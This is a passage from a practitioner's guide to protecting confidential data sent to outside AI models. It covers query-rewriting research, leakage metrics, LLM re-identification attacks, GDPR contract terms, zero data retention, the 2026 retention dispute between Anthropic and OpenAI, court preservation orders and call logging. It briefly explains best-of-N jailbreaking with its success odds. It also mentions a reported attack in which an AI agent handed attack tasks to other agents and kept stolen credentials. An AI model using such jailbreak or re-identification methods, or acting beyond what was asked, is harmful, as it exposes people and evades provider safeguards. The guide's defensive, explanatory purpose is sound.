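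PAPILLON used a fixed notion of what was private, whereas Ramírez and colleagues let each user decide with a short instruction such as "keep my job and location private, but you can mention my children". They collected 15,282 real queries in 64 languages and generated an instruction for each. They trained small local models on examples of successful rewriting and used GPT-4o as the outside model.

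Their best system, based on Llama 3.1 8B, matched or beat GPT-4o's answer to the original query 68% of the time, compared with 44% for the same local model working alone. It leaked 6% of the details that users wanted to protect. A 70B Llama model reached about the same quality without special training but leaked 12%. Presidio with reversible placeholders succeeded 51% of the time and leaked 39%.

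The system leaked no protected email addresses or card numbers in the test queries, but it leaked names in 2% of them, religion in 12% and habits in 10%. Religion and habits are harder to remove because a text can reveal them without stating them. The researchers also found that models were more likely to share details that seemed to suit the context, even when the user had asked for privacy.

### Removing details by type or by need

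A peanut allergy matters when someone asks for hiking snacks but not when the same person asks for a program to rename files. Huang, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Need to Know*, use this example to show why a filter that removes fixed types of information lets through sensitive facts that are not on its list and removes facts that the answer depends on. *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (2026) likewise found that the value of a sensitive detail depends on what the user wants and on which other details are present.

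Huang and colleagues built a set of 3,167 queries and marked the details each task needed and the sensitive ones it did not. Presidio left at least one unneeded sensitive detail in 89.6% of the general queries, but in only 1.8% of those based on medical exam questions. PAPILLON, running on Llama 3.1 8B, did so in 3.0% of the general queries and 46.7% of the medical ones, so a buyer who saw results for only one group would choose the wrong tool for the other.

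The researchers then trained their own rewriter, a model with 3 billion parameters, by scoring its attempts. If any unneeded sensitive detail survived, the score was −1. Otherwise it was:

score = (share of needed details kept)^α × length factor

The exponent α is between 0 and 1, which gives the model extra credit for the first few needed details it keeps. The length factor stops the model from padding its query with text that might include needed details. It is 1 for a rewrite no longer than the target and falls to about 0.61 for one 50% too long.

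This rewriter left an unneeded sensitive detail in 8.0% of the general queries and 4.2% of the medical ones. When the researchers trained it without the privacy penalty, the figure for general queries rose to 49.7%. When they trained it without the reward for keeping needed details, the share of those details it kept in the medical queries fell from 71.0% to 29.9%.

Rewriting can also add private information. Across the methods that Huang and colleagues compared, 7.2% of rewritten queries contained a sensitive detail that was not in the original. One rewritten query, about a child who had suddenly turned pale, added that the child had a pet Chihuahua. An invented detail reveals nothing true about the patient, but it can mislead the outside model.

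PrivScope also selects the details a task needs and then makes them less precise. An exact address can become a neighbourhood, a city or a region, and a toothache can become a "dental concern". The developers tested different levels of precision on sample tasks in advance and chose the vaguest one that still produced a usable answer. Account numbers stay on the device, where the assistant can use them later to complete a booking.

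Seeam and colleagues tested PrivScope on 100 medical booking tasks, with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the device and three commercial models outside it. Leakage of facts from the user's stored profile fell from 17.7% to zero. An attacking model that tried to recover private values from the payload succeeded 23.1% of the time, down from 64.3%. But 88% of the tasks still revealed at least one sensitive fact, compared with 96% without protection. PrivScope therefore keeps stored data out of the payload well, but is much weaker at hiding what users put in their own requests.

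Simply telling the local model to rewrite the payload more privately worked less well. The attacker recovered 39.6% of the private values, and with some local models the rewrite was longer than the original.

### Asking a different question

A drug company's question about one protein in one kind of cell could reveal its research plans, even if the question contains no personal data. *Beyond Local vs. External* (Yao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents GTKA, which addresses this risk by never sending the original question. A local model writes nine general questions on related subjects, the outside model answers them, and the local model combines the answers.

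In one example, a researcher wants to know how a particular signalling pathway affects cartilage cells. The outside model receives questions about how cells stop breaking down certain proteins and how proteins enter the nucleus. The local model then applies the general answers to cartilage.

GTKA trains the local model against an attacker, a second model that tries to reconstruct the original question from the nine general ones. Each set of questions earns a reward:

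reward = ⅔ × answer quality − ⅓ × leakage

Answer quality is the similarity between the final answer and a reference answer, and leakage is the similarity between the attacker's reconstruction and the real question. The researchers trained the two models in turn for five rounds, so that the question writer faced a better attacker each time.

The tests of GTKA used biomedical and legal questions and two pairs of models. With Qwen2.5 3B as the local model and Qwen-Turbo as the outside model, GTKA closed 58% of the gap between them on the biomedical questions, measured by ROUGE-L, which scores word overlap with the reference answer. The privacy gain over four earlier methods was small. An attacker picking the true source of a question from a list that included decoys was right 18.4% of the time with GTKA, compared with 19.3% to 21.5% for the earlier methods. All nine questions went to the same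 provider, which could study them together.

For calculations, *Collaborative LLM Numerical Reasoning with Local Data Protection* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that changes the subject and numbers of a query but preserves its logic. Suppose an airline spent $9,896 million on fuel, which was 23.6% of its operating expenses, and an analyst wants to know its total operating expenses. The local model turns this into a question about a company whose advertising revenue was $19,470 million, or 35% of its total revenue. The outside model returns a short program that divides the amount by the percentage. The airline's computer then runs the program on the real figures and gets about $41,932 million.

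The insurer could use the same method to ask for a formula that splits a claim between two policies. The method would not help with a letter, because the letter has to state the facts of the case.

### Measuring leakage

The simplest measure counts the private details that survive. PAPILLON's measure is:

leakage = private details still present in the rewritten query ÷ private details in the original query

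Marta's original query contains eight private details: her name, age, job, city and injury, the date of the accident, the doctor's name and the proposed end of treatment. The placeholder version keeps her age, job and injury, so its leakage is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%. The rewritten version scores zero because it mentions none of the eight. The formula gives her age the same weight as her name and doesn't count anything a reader could infer.

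Researchers usually have another language model judge whether a confidential detail remains in the rewritten query. PAPILLON checked its judge against human reviewers, and a majority of them agreed with its leakage scores 86% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge reported a leak that the reviewers didn't see.

Later studies count different things:

| System or method | What counts as private | What the score measures | Reported result |
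|---|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON | Explicit details in the query | Share of details that survive | 7.5% |
| User instructions | Whatever the user chose to protect | Share of protected details stated or implied | 6% |
| Rewriter trained on need | Sensitive details the task does not need | Share of queries with at least one left | 8.0% general, 4.2% medical |
| PrivScope | Facts from the request, profile and earlier tasks | Share of tasks revealing at least one | 88% |
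| GTKA | The purpose of the question | How often an attacker's first guess is right | 11% to 23% |
| Changed subject and numbers | Every word except very common ones | Whether a judge finds original information in the new text | 4% to 6% |

These figures cannot be ranked against each other because they measure different things. If every query contained ten private details and one always remained after rewriting, PAPILLON's measure would give 10%, while a count of affected queries would give 100%. GTKA's score also depends on how many decoys the attacker has to choose from and how similar they are to the true source.

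The same system can get very different scores on the same queries. Li, Yu and Hirschberg reran PAPILLON on its original test set, with a new judge and new tuning that did not penalise leakage. After tuning, leakage ranged from 11% to 67% depending on the local model. With Llama 3.1 8B it was 36%, almost five times the original figure.

A stricter definition can also change the result for a single system. When Huang and colleagues used a judge model to check for inferences and identifying combinations as well as surviving details, it flagged a problem in 68.4% of their own rewriter's queries. An organisation choosing a tool should therefore test all candidates on the same sample of its own queries, with the same judge.

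### Identifying people from what remains

Someone who knew that a van had hit a bus in Ghent in March could identify Marta from the redacted query without seeing her name. Her age, sex, job and injury narrow the search, and a local newspaper may have reported the accident.

One way to estimate this risk is k-anonymity, the number of people who fit a description. Suppose a country has 20,000 bus drivers, of whom 10% are women, 3% of those women are 38, and 1% of that group tore a knee ligament this year. The expected number of matches is:

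20,000 × 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.6

The description probably fits nobody except Marta. Li, Yu and Hirschberg automated this calculation by having a language model estimate the population and each percentage. The estimates are rough because they come from the model's general knowledge, not from census data. If the model had too little information to estimate a population, it used a figure of 400 million, which could make a revealing query look safe.

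Language models can also search the web for the person. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, created 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages, then told models to identify those people. The five strongest set-ups, all with web search, identified 47% to 48% of them. Some models identified 15% to 28% without search, from what they had learned in training.

The researchers then tried several defences on 143 interviews that at least one of 12 set-ups had identified. Masking names with Presidio reduced average accuracy only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The useful clues were ordinary phrases, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a time period. Paraphrasing the masked text reduced accuracy to 45.9%. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%, but some models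 treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person.

Telling the attacking models to respect privacy had the largest effect, reducing accuracy to 21.6%. The instruction is weak protection against a provider or intruder, who can leave it out. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name in its search results.

These rates would overstate the risk for most insurance claimants, who have less written about them online. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that passed their checks. They had no list of true identities, so they could not tell how many matches were wrong or how many they had missed. A wrong match also causes harm, because it links a stranger to someone else's medical history.

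How much an attacker can recover depends on what the attacker already knows. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, used a 4-billion-parameter model to fill in masked details in 127 European human rights cases. With general background material, such as legal reports and case summaries, the model restored about 15% of the masked details exactly. When that material included the original judgments, it restored 57%.

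A provider that has answered thousands of an insurer's queries has some of this background knowledge. If the application always calls Marta "Person A", the provider can combine everything it receives about Person A over a year. The application should therefore use new placeholders for each conversation, although a rare injury or an unusual job may still link the conversations.

### When too little is left

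Critics can object that organisations query outside models to get better answers, and that removing the facts of the case defeats that purpose. Results from the PAPILLON tests support this objection. GPT-4o-mini scored 88.2 for quality on the original queries but 77.2 on redacted ones. The local model alone scored 81.5 on the original queries, so sending redacted queries out gave worse answers than using the local model.

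Vague questions can have the same effect. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests on financial questions, a small local model reached 71% of GPT-4o's accuracy when it worked alone, but only 64% when it asked GPT-4o for a hint based on a general description of the problem. On Huang and colleagues' medical questions, PAPILLON with Llama 3.1 8B answered 49.2% correctly, while the local model alone answered 60.7%.

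Better rewriting improves accuracy. On the same financial questions, the method that changes the subject and numbers reached 88% of GPT-4o's accuracy. Huang and colleagues' own rewriter raised the local model's medical score from 60.7% to 66.7%, about a third of the way to the 79.5% that GPT-4o scored when it received the full question.

The objection holds for crude removal and for tasks where the private facts are the evidence, such as a diagnosis. It is weaker when the outside model contributes a skill that the organisation can separate from the facts, such as writing a clear letter or finding a formula. Its strength also depends on how much better the outside model is than the local one. PAPILLON's full system scored 85.5, only four points above its local model, a difference of about nine of the 237 test queries. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and a better local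 model would rewrite queries more accurately and depend less on the outside model.

The insurer can run a trial to find out whether rewriting helps with its own work. It writes 200 invented claims and has its adjusters compare three answers to each without knowing where they came from: one from the local model alone, one from the outside model given the full text, and one from the outside model given a rewritten query. If the rewritten queries produce no better answers than the local model, the insurer has no reason to send them. If they produce better answers for letters but not for medical questions, it can allow rewriting for letters alone, and only when a well-informed outsider could learn nothing about a particular claimant from the text sent.

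## Contract terms on retention, training and access

Once data passes a filter and reaches the provider's servers, the customer depends on what the provider has agreed to do with it. The agreement usually consists of a main contract that sets prices and liability, a data-processing agreement that covers personal data, and web pages that describe how long each product stores text. Providers can often change the web pages without the customer's signature, so a customer should copy any promise it relies on into the main contract. That contract should also specify which document prevails if two conflict.

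The contract for a model can depend on where the customer buys it. Anthropic's *API and data retention*, a guide for developers, says that Anthropic is the data processor for customers who buy Claude directly or through Microsoft Foundry. For customers who buy it through Amazon Bedrock or as a Google-managed service on Google Cloud, the cloud company is the data processor and its terms apply.

### What Article 28 requires

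Article 28 of the GDPR sets the minimum content of a data-processing agreement. The agreement must be in writing and must describe the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of personal data, the groups of people concerned, and the controller's rights and duties. For the insurer, "Summarising injury claims and drafting letters to claimants, using policy details and medical reports" is a much better description than "Providing AI services", which would be too vague to cite if the provider did anything else.

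The agreement must also require the processor to:

- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise
- bind everyone who handles the data to confidentiality
- take the security measures that Article 32 demands
- use subprocessors only with the controller's authorisation and under the same data-protection duties
- help the controller respond to people who ask to see, correct or delete their data
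- help the controller with security, breach reports and impact assessments
- delete or return the data when the service ends, whichever the controller chooses
- give the controller the information it needs to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits and inspections

The processor must also warn the controller if it believes that an instruction breaks data-protection law.

Article 28 of the GDPR sets no retention period, does not mention training and protects only personal data. It does not protect an insurer's pricing formula, for example, so the main contract needs a confidentiality clause that covers all the data sent to the model.

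### Purpose and training

A provider may promise to use data only to provide its service but define the service broadly. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (February 2024) counted "insights, reporting, analytics, and platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" as part of providing the service. A customer who objects to analytics has to negotiate a narrower definition.

OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data. Such a promise should define training, because otherwise a provider could avoid training its language models on customers' prompts but still use the prompts to train the smaller classifiers that look for misuse. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic rules out both kinds of training in its newest arrangement for enterprise customers.

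Staff can also give a provider data without meaning to. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* explains that when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic keeps the data associated with that feedback for five years. If the contract permits it, Anthropic may also anonymise an organisation's data for research or statistics and keep it for longer. The customer can strike out that permission and tell staff not to use the feedback buttons on confidential work.

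### Retention and deletion

By default, Anthropic deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, and OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for up to 30 days. Both can keep data longer to meet legal requirements or prevent misuse. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a conversation as breaking its usage policy, Anthropic can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

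An innocent customer can trigger a flag. For example, an insurer's fraud team may look like forgers when it asks how criminals forge medical letters. The insurer should therefore ask for notice when the provider keeps flagged text, and for a way to contest the flag.

The contract should set a deadline for deleting backups as well as the main copy. It should also cover data that the customer deletes during the contract. In OpenAI's older Assistants interface, for example, objects stay on OpenAI's servers for 30 days after the customer deletes them, and indefinitely if they are never deleted. A written confirmation of deletion is useful evidence in a dispute, but the customer cannot verify it.

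### Human review

A contract term that promises no human review usually has an exception for flagged content. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which applies to its most capable models, says that staff cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after a conversation is flagged, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Eligible customers can get their own access logs.

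The provider may also use other companies to review content. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* describes outside companies that help review flagged content and that keep samples until the review is over. A clause that limits access to "authorised personnel" leaves it unclear whether a contractor's staff are included. A customer that sends health records or legal advice should ask who the reviewers are, which country they work in and what duty of confidentiality they have.

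### Subprocessors

The customer, as controller, can approve each subprocessor separately or give a general authorisation. With a general authorisation, the provider must tell the customer about any change and let it object. A large provider is unlikely to drop a supplier because one customer objects, so the right to object is of little use unless the customer can also end the contract without a penalty. The notice period should be long enough for the customer to move its work elsewhere.

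Lawyers call the duty to pass the same terms down the chain "flow-down". If a subprocessor breaks those terms, Article 28 makes the original processor fully liable to the controller. The controller still has no contract with the subprocessor, which can break terms it has agreed to. Notion says its contract barred Fireworks from keeping the chats that attackers may have taken, but that Fireworks kept them.

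Connected tools are usually outside this chain. When an OpenAI model calls another company's tool server, that company's own retention policy applies.

### Location

A provider that promises to store data in a region may still process it elsewhere. As of late November 2026, OpenAI offered both storage and processing in the United States and Europe and, for some models, in the United Arab Emirates. In the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia, India, Singapore and South Korea it offered only storage, so it could process a British customer's prompt abroad.

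OpenAI also excludes "system data" from its location promise, including account details, usage statistics, support requests and the schemas that define the structure of a model's output. If an engineer at the insurer puts a fraud suspect's name into a schema, the name can leave the region even though the prompt does not. Regional service costs 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

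Where data is stored also does not determine which governments can demand it or whether the rules on transfers abroad apply.

### Security, breach notice and audit

Security clauses often require only "appropriate" measures, the word used in Article 32 of the GDPR. The customer can attach a list of specific measures, such as encryption of stored text, separate keys for each customer and a log of each time staff open customer data. A list makes it easier to prove that the provider broke the contract, but it has to allow for better methods later.

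Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a processor must report a personal data breach to the controller "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. The controller then usually has 72 hours to tell its regulator. Since "undue" is vague, the customer should ask for a fixed limit, such as 24 hours. The limit should run from when the provider reasonably suspects a breach, because confirming one can take weeks. The clause should also cover breaches at subprocessors and breaches that expose only business secrets.

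Article 28 gives the controller a right to audit, but providers with thousands of customers will not want each customer inspecting their data centres, so most offer a report from an outside auditor instead. The customer should check which products the report covers and over what period, and keep a right to inspect after a breach or when a regulator asks. Establishing that a provider's software deletes data takes a different kind of test from an audit that checks whether the provider has a deletion policy.

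### Liability

The liability clause determines how much of the customer's loss the provider will pay. Suppose the insurer pays 120,000 euros a year and the provider limits its liability to one year's fees. If a breach exposed 30 days of confidential queries, the provider would owe less than 0.3% of the insurer's 45-million-euro loss.

Customers can ask for a higher limit on the provider's liability for data breaches and no limit for deliberate misuse, such as secretly training on the data. The contract should also list the costs the customer can recover, including investigations, letters to claimants and legal fees, because many contracts exclude "indirect" losses without defining them.

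A liability limit agreed between the two companies doesn't bind the claimants. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, a person harmed by a breach can claim full compensation from any controller or processor responsible for the damage. The company that pays can then seek a share from the others, though the contract may restrict how much it recovers.

### What zero data retention leaves out

Zero data retention (ZDR) is the strongest retention term most customers can get, but it is a set of promises about particular products, and each provider writes its own definition.

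Customers must apply for zero data retention (ZDR), and OpenAI and Anthropic approve each customer individually. OpenAI makes approved customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies. Anthropic turns ZDR on for one organisation at a time, so a subsidiary with its own account needs separate approval. Neither company offers ZDR on consumer plans. Anthropic's ZDR also excludes the ordinary chat windows of its Team and Enterprise plans and the test page where developers try out prompts. If an actuary tries a confidential prompt on that page before putting it into the application, ZDR does not cover that test.

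Within an approved account, some features have to store data in order to work:

| Item | OpenAI under ZDR | Anthropic under ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Stored until deletion | Stored until deletion or a set expiry date |
| Batch jobs | Stored until deletion | Stored for 29 days |
| Code that the model runs on the provider's machines | Files last as long as the temporary workspace | Stored for up to 30 days |
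| Prompt cache | Encrypted, for up to 24 hours | In memory until the cache expires |
| Text or images that automated checks flag | Images that may show child sexual abuse | Text, for up to two years |

A zero data retention (ZDR) arrangement does not block features that store data. Anthropic's API accepts a batch job from a ZDR customer, and Anthropic treats the job as the customer's choice to step outside the arrangement for that data. Under Anthropic's separate arrangement for US health data, the API normally rejects a request that uses a feature the arrangement doesn't cover. A ZDR customer can get similar protection by using its own gateway to block features that store data.

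The prompt cache holds numbers the model computed from the text. The insurer should give these numbers the same data class as the text, as it does with embeddings. Anthropic also caches output schemas for up to 24 hours after their last use.

A provider can keep information about a customer's text after the text itself is gone. Under zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI's automated checks also send the company a signal about the type of risky activity they detect. Each signal may contain only a category and a severity, but a series from one customer could reveal that its security team was investigating a break-in.

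OpenAI also offers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which customers can easily confuse with ZDR. It keeps prompts and answers out of the abuse logs, but the application can still ask OpenAI to store responses, and OpenAI's newer main interface stores them by default. Under ZDR, OpenAI ignores requests to store responses through that interface.

### How many queries each term leaves exposed

The number of queries a provider holds is the number it receives each day multiplied by the days it keeps them. For the insurer's 300 confidential queries a day:

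| Term | Confidential queries held |
|---|---|
| 24-hour prompt cache | Up to 300, in encoded form |
| ZDR, with 1% of queries flagged and kept for two years | 2,190 |
| Batch jobs kept for 29 days | 8,700 |
| 30-day retention | 9,000 |
| Files kept until deletion, after one year | 109,500 |

In the second row, flagged queries build up over two years because the exception lasts about 24 times as long as the standard period. The 1% is only an illustration, so a customer should ask the provider for the real figure.

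### The dispute over 30-day retention

A ZDR agreement might not cover the next model the provider releases, as Anthropic's customers learned in 2026.

On 29 March, Anthropic's leadership received an internal report from its safety staff on how new retention policies could improve the company's safeguards. A new retention rule took effect on 9 June, when Anthropic designated Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "Covered Models". To use them, customers had to let Anthropic, or the cloud company they bought through, keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

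The rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* says, but only for the new models. A customer could also turn on retention in one workspace (a separate section of its account) and keep zero retention in the rest.

Many businesses refused to use Fable 5. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on the model because Anthropic would have stored the foundation's private questions. In a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that the retention rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not adopt a similar one. It nevertheless called the rule essential for catching attacks that span many requests.

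OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep offering ZDR to eligible API customers and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). Under PSP, automated systems would look for patterns across a customer's requests while the text stayed in storage the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under the customer's encryption keys. OpenAI staff would learn the type of risk found but could not read the text.

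The next day, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), customers can keep the stored text in their own cloud accounts while automated systems check it for misuse. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR. Anthropic says it developed EFS with more than 100 customers, so the work had probably begun before OpenAI's post, though competition may have affected the timing. That month, Nvidia and two other companies reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models.

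*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. EFS is in public beta for eligible organisations.

### What stored records can catch

Anthropic's main argument is that some attacks are invisible in any single request. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden question in the hope that one gets through. If each version had a 0.5% chance of success, 300 versions would give the attacker a good chance:

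1 − 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

A provider may be able to catch this attack without storing text, by counting the requests its classifiers block. Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ZDR. The case for storing text is much stronger when each request looks harmless on its own. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI's Aleah Houze gives the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in another, about remote access or what security tools can detect. If a classifier checks each conversation separately, there are no grounds for blocking either.

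In September, according to Pogorelec, Anthropic described a real attack of this kind against about 50 organisations, in which an AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Monitoring can also protect the customer by revealing when someone using a stolen access key behaves unlike the customer's staff, as a thief may, or when an AI agent does things nobody asked for.

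Customers object that storing copies of their data to catch a few attackers puts everyone at risk, because others can steal, demand or misuse the copies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* adds that customers don't know what counts as "unsafe", since neither company has published specific criteria. Some customers cannot let a provider store copies without breaking promises to their own clients. Others would have to notify every client that a new company was holding the client's data.

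Both sides are right about the risk that concerns them, but neither company has published figures on how many attacks it has caught using stored text that other signals would have missed. Without those figures, a customer can't judge whether 30 days of retention are needed or seven would do. OpenAI implicitly accepts much of Anthropic's argument, because PSP also depends on keeping text for a time. The companies now disagree more about who should hold the records than about whether to keep them.

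### The rules in force in December 2026

A customer's choices depend on the model and on whether the provider considers it eligible:

| Arrangement | Who can use it | Where the text is stored |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard terms for Fable and Mythos | Anyone with access to the model | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for at least 30 days |
| Anthropic's temporary ZDR for Fable | Eligible customers, for their own internal applications | Nowhere, unless an exception applies |
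| Anthropic's EFS | Eligible organisations | The customer's cloud account |
| OpenAI's ZDR | Approved API customers | Nowhere, unless an exception applies |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | Approved API customers who set up storage | Storage that the customer controls |
| OpenAI's Private Retention with PSP | Customers whom OpenAI notifies | OpenAI's servers, encrypted |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Customers whom OpenAI notifies | OpenAI's servers, for flagged text |

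Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models under the 30-day rule: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic can add models to the list, and it can change or withdraw the temporary ZDR arrangement, including in response to misuse. Older Claude models remain available under customers' existing ZDR agreements.

The last two rows of the table qualify OpenAI's August promise. OpenAI may make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer after telling the customer in writing. Under Private Retention, it stores the customer's text but excludes it from human review unless the law requires such review. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose to investigate or prevent severe risks, its staff may read text that its classifiers flag. OpenAI therefore offers ZDR but can impose retention on particular customers, while Anthropic requires retention for its strongest models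 but grants exceptions.

EFS changes who holds the text, but Anthropic's software still has to read it. On Amazon Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the checks. When the checks find something suspicious, the customer gets a report, called a Safety Case, that contains no prompts or answers, and the customer's own security staff investigate. Customer-held storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review were separate options when Anthropic announced EFS, so a customer should confirm that it has turned on all three. Support for Microsoft Foundry was still to come in late November.

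The customer also pays for the storage and has to protect it. An insurer that chose EFS would have a rolling store of 9,000 confidential queries in its own cloud account. Intruders could attack that store, and a claimant's lawyers could request it in a lawsuit.

### When a court orders a provider to keep data

A court can order a provider to keep data even if a retention clause requires the provider to delete it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and later argued that OpenAI was deleting chats that might be evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge at the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

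The order covered API customers without ZDR and the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, including chats that users had deleted. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers who used ZDR. OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it never had their data.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties that Wang approved on 9 October. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and preserve data from accounts the Times had identified.

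If the insurer had been an API customer with 30-day retention, OpenAI would have held 9,000 of its confidential queries on the day of the order. Over the next 136 days, OpenAI would have received another 40,800 and deleted none, so it would have held 49,800 in total, even though the insurer had no part in the lawsuit and had broken no rule.

A provider may also have to give stored records to its opponent in a lawsuit. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

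A provider with European customers may also have to choose between breaking its duties under the GDPR and defying an American judge. Article 28 of the GDPR lets a processor depart from the controller's instructions when EU or national law requires it, but an American court order does not count as either. Under Article 48, a foreign court's order does not by itself make a transfer of personal data lawful. The contract can require the provider to tell the customer about an order where the law allows, challenge one that is too broad and hand over as little data as possible. These duties give the customer time to object in court, although the judge may still reject the objection.

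Zero data retention (ZDR) gives the best protection against court-ordered disclosure because courts usually ask for records that already exist, but the protection is not absolute. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a federal court in California ordered a file-sharing website to start saving data that had existed only in its server's temporary memory. A court could apply the same reasoning to a prompt that a provider holds for a few seconds.

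In American lawsuits, a party must produce documents within its "possession, custody, or control". No court seems to have decided how this rule applies to EFS and PSP. Anthropic could argue that it has no control over logs in a customer's cloud account, while an opponent could point out that Anthropic's software reads them every day. Customers who hold their own encryption keys would have a better argument that the provider lacks control, especially if they can shut it out at any time.

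### The insurer's contract

The insurer opens negotiations with the provider that runs its outside model, so that it can stop buying through the marketplace. The provider offers its standard terms, and the insurer's lawyers ask for changes:

| Term | Provider's standard offer | What the insurer obtains | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No training of language models | No training of any model or classifier | The insurer cannot see whether the provider complies |
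| Retention | 30 days | ZDR, with a list of permitted features | Flagged text, for up to 90 days |
| New models | Terms may differ | ZDR for any model the insurer turns on, or a refusal of the request | The insurer may have to go without the newest model |
| Human review | By authorised personnel | Only by named teams in the EU, with a notice each time | The notice may come after the review |
| Subprocessors | 14 days' notice of changes | 60 days' notice and a right to leave | Subprocessors' own failures |
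| Breach notice | Without undue delay | 24 hours after a reasonable suspicion | Breaches that nobody detects |
| Liability | One year's fees | 5 million euros for data breaches | Most of the loss from a large breach |

The third change comes from the Fable dispute. If the provider releases a model that requires retention, its API must reject the insurer's requests to that model until the claims director agrees to the new terms.

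ZDR reduces the stored queries from 9,000 to only those the provider flags. If it flags 1%, or three a day, it will hold 270 at any time under the 90-day retention limit. At 5,000 euros each, a breach that exposed all 270 would cost 1.35 million euros, which is within the liability limit. If the provider broke its promise and kept 30 days of queries, a breach that exposed all 9,000 would cost 45 million euros, and the liability limit would cover only about a ninth of that.

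The claims director signs the contract and moves the 9,700 harmless queries to the new account. She keeps the 300 confidential ones on the local model until the security team has set up logging and tested what the provider does with invented claims.

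## Logging external calls and responding to a provider's leak

When a provider announces a leak, a customer needs to know which of its own queries the provider received. It can find out only if its software logged each call to an outside model. The gateway is the natural place to keep this log, but if some calls bypass the gateway, the lack of a matching record doesn't prove that the data was never sent.

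### What each record holds

The software should write the first part of a record before it sends the payload, so that a crash still leaves a trace. It should also record failed calls and retries separately. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a breach in which attackers copied every request that researchers sent during a few short periods, including some the provider had rejected before any model ran.

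Suppose that one of the insurer's adjusters pastes two sentences from a hospital letter into the tool for looking up policy wording. The sentences contain a diagnosis, along with a link and a passcode for downloading the claimant's scans. The tool treats everything typed into it as internal, and the detector misses the problem. The record might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | Question it helps answer |
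|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 July 2026, 14:32:07 UTC | Did the call fall within the period of a leak? |
| User or agent | Adjuster 0172, policy-wording tool | Who can explain the query? |
| Data class | Internal, the tool's default | Which rule did the software apply? |
| Policy version | Data rules, version 7 | What did the rules allow that day? |
| Detector result | Version 2.3, score 0.34, limit 0.40, passed | Why did the query leave? |
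| Route requested | Marketplace, any provider | Which companies could have received it? |
| Route used | Together AI, according to the marketplace | Which company answered? |
| Model | GLM-5.2 | Does the provider's notice cover this model? |
| Retention setting | ZDR not requested | What had the insurer asked the provider to keep? |
| Request numbers | Marketplace 59302, provider 77c1e | Can those companies find the call in their own records? |
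| Result and size | Answered, 1,212 tokens sent, 1,212 billed | Did the call succeed, and did anyone add text? |
| Payload | Keyed fingerprint of each part, encrypted copy 8841 | What did the insurer send? |

The size field can reveal some tampering. The Hacker News reports that one seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, which a customer could notice by comparing its own token count with the bill.

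The record should leave out the access key the application uses to log in to the provider. Debugging tools that save whole failed requests often save this key too.

In a dispute, the provider may argue that the insurer edited its log afterwards. To counter this, the software can store a hash of the previous record in each new one. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a text, and any change to the text produces a different string. If the insurer sends the day's last hash to its auditor every evening, it cannot later alter an old record without creating a mismatch, either within the log or with the auditor's copy.

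### The log as a target

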